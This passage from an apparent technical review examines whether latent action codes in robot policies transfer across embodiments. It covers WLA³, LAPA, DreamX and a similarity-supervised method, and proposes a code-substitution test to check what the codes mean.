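WLA³ did best, but a probe with its accuracy would still be wrong about four times out of five on the other body. CLAP's codes could be read fairly well within one kind of body but almost not at all across the two. The human and robot codes could still have something in common despite these low scores. If every robot code differed from the matching human code by the same fixed amount, a probe fitted to human video could fail on robot video, even though a simple correction would fix it.

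*Improving Cross-embodiment Transfer in Latent Action Models with Action-Similarity Supervision* (Alvarez, Caballero and colleagues, 2026) measured transfer by how well robots performed. Two simulated two-armed robots, an Aloha and a Franka, each demonstrated three different tasks. The researchers trained one policy on both robots' demonstrations to predict latent actions, and a separate decoder for each robot converted these into joint commands. They then tested each robot on the tasks that only the other had demonstrated.

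Their method uses action labels without asking the codes to predict the actions. In simplified form, it adds the loss

$$L_{\text{sim}} = \sum_{i \neq j} \big(\cos(z_i, z_j) - S_{ij}\big)^2$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the codes for two recorded movements and $S_{ij}$ measures how similar the real movements are. Suppose both robots raise a gripper by 5 cm. Their joint commands differ, but the gripper movements match, so $S_{ij}$ is close to 1 and training pushes the two codes in the same direction.

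| What the policy learned to predict | Tasks shown by the same robot | Tasks shown only by the other robot |
|---|---|---|
| Joint commands | 53.7% | 24.0% |
| Codes learned without labels | 62.7% | 36.0% |
| Codes trained to predict joint commands | 65.7% | 34.0% |
| Codes matched by similarity of gripper movement, across robots | 69.3% | 61.3% |

Training the codes to predict commands slightly reduced the error of the robots' decoders, from 0.017 to 0.015, but did not improve success on the other robot's tasks. Making one robot's commands easier to recover from the codes therefore does not necessarily make the codes better at transferring a skill to another robot.

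Alvarez and colleagues also tested whether the codes reveal which robot made a movement. A small classifier identified the robot with 100% accuracy from every set of codes they tested. Transfer success varied widely between these sets, so the classifier's accuracy cannot explain why some codes transfer better than others. It is also weak evidence that the codes record the body itself, because each robot performed different tasks and the classifier could have recognised the task. The robot could be identified with 77.9% accuracy even from the gripper movements, which contain no joint values.

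In a further experiment, the researchers encoded recordings of a third robot, a UR5, with the existing latent action model and trained only a new decoder for the robot. The decoder recovered the commands fairly well, with an error of 0.008. When the simulated UR5 replayed decoded recordings, it rang a bell in two of three attempts and pressed an alarm clock in one of three. But when the existing policy chose the codes from camera images of the UR5, the robot failed in all 300 attempts. The codes contained usable information about the UR5's movements, but the policy could not produce suitable codes for that robot.

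DreamX is the most direct example of transfer from a person to a real robot. Kim and colleagues extracted codes from a video of a person and decoded them into commands, giving the decoder only the codes and the robot's starting position. The robot ran open loop, without camera images. It reproduced the strokes of a handwritten letter N, pushed an object forward and then left, and moved both arms in a pushing task.

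Because the decoder received no images, the information about movement had to come from the codes. The codes may reflect more than the video, since DreamX's encoder also receives a written instruction. Kim and colleagues present the transfers as examples, which show that the method can work but not how often. The decoder also learned from labeled robot recordings how to produce commands, although its training included no matched pairs of human and robot videos.

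### Whether the codes survive in the deployed policy

LAPA predicts latent codes only during pretraining. Ye, Jang and colleagues then replace the latent head and retrain the language model before the robot runs. The final policy outputs no codes, so a person who had correctly labeled all 4,096 of them still couldn't use the labels to interpret the arm's movements.

Engineers could reattach the old head to see whether the retrained network still predicts the codes. Even a good match would not show that the commands depend on the codes, because the network could derive each separately from the same image. For Language Table, the researchers trained the policy to write a short direction such as "move up" before each command, which is much easier for an observer to read than a code. On robots with seven-dimensional commands, they found that this helped little and left it out.

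Other designs keep latent actions while the robot runs, but in different roles.

| Design | Role of the latent action at run time | Can it affect the commands? |
|---|---|---|
| LAPA | None | No |
| WLA³ | The policy generates it together with the commands | Yes, while both are still unfinished |
| villa-X and the DreamX policy | The command network receives latent actions or features of them, along with other inputs | Yes, but the network may rely on the other inputs |
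| Alvarez and colleagues' policy | A decoder converts it into commands and receives nothing else | Yes, it determines them |

WLA³ denoises latent actions and commands together, then executes only the commands. In the researchers' tests, predicting latent actions as well as commands raised average success from 76.3% to 79.8%. The gain could come from better training, as with image prediction in GR-1, so it does not prove that the robot follows its latent actions.

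The DreamX policy completed an average of 96.7% of the steps in a drawer-closing test, but its command network also receives the camera image, the instruction and the robot's state. The network could have learned to close drawers from those inputs alone. villa-X's command network could also be acting without relying on latent actions, because it was trained partly without them.

Only the separate decoders in Alvarez and colleagues' design guarantee that the commands depend on the code, but they do not make the code easy to read. The robots' commands are target joint positions, and the decoder receives no information about where the arm is except through the code. The code therefore apparently has to contain the arm's pose as well as its movement, so a label such as "4 cm to the left" would describe only part of it.

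### A test that would settle a code's meaning

A convincing test would use a code's label to predict what the robot will do, then change the code and observe the robot. Researchers could randomly sample codes that the policy uses and label them in one set of scenes. Then, without changing the labels, they would write down the movement they expect in new scenes, including some with a different camera position.

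Next, they would substitute each code into the running policy and keep the weights, image and instruction the same. The effect on the commands is

$$\Delta a = a(o, l, z') - a(o, l, z)$$

where $z$ is the code that the policy chose and $z'$ is the substitute. If $z$ means "forward 2 cm" and $z'$ means "back 3 cm", the gripper should end up 5 cm further back than it otherwise would. The substitutes should be codes from other recordings, not zeros or noise. Two codes with the same label should also produce the same movement.

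The pattern of errors would show whether the policy uses the code and whether the code has a fixed meaning. If the commands stay the same, the policy does not use the code, however well a probe can read it. If the gripper moves back when the camera is behind the robot and forward when it is in front, the label should refer to the picture instead of the robot. If the movement changes differently in every scene, the policy uses the code but the code has no fixed meaning.

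Alvarez and colleagues' design would suit this test, because engineers can replace a latent action just before it reaches the decoder. LAPA's final policy has no code to replace. DreamX's human-to-robot transfer comes closest to the full test, because the human video shows what the robot should do and the robot may do something else. But it does not include the substitution, which would give the robot the codes for a different letter and check whether it writes that letter.
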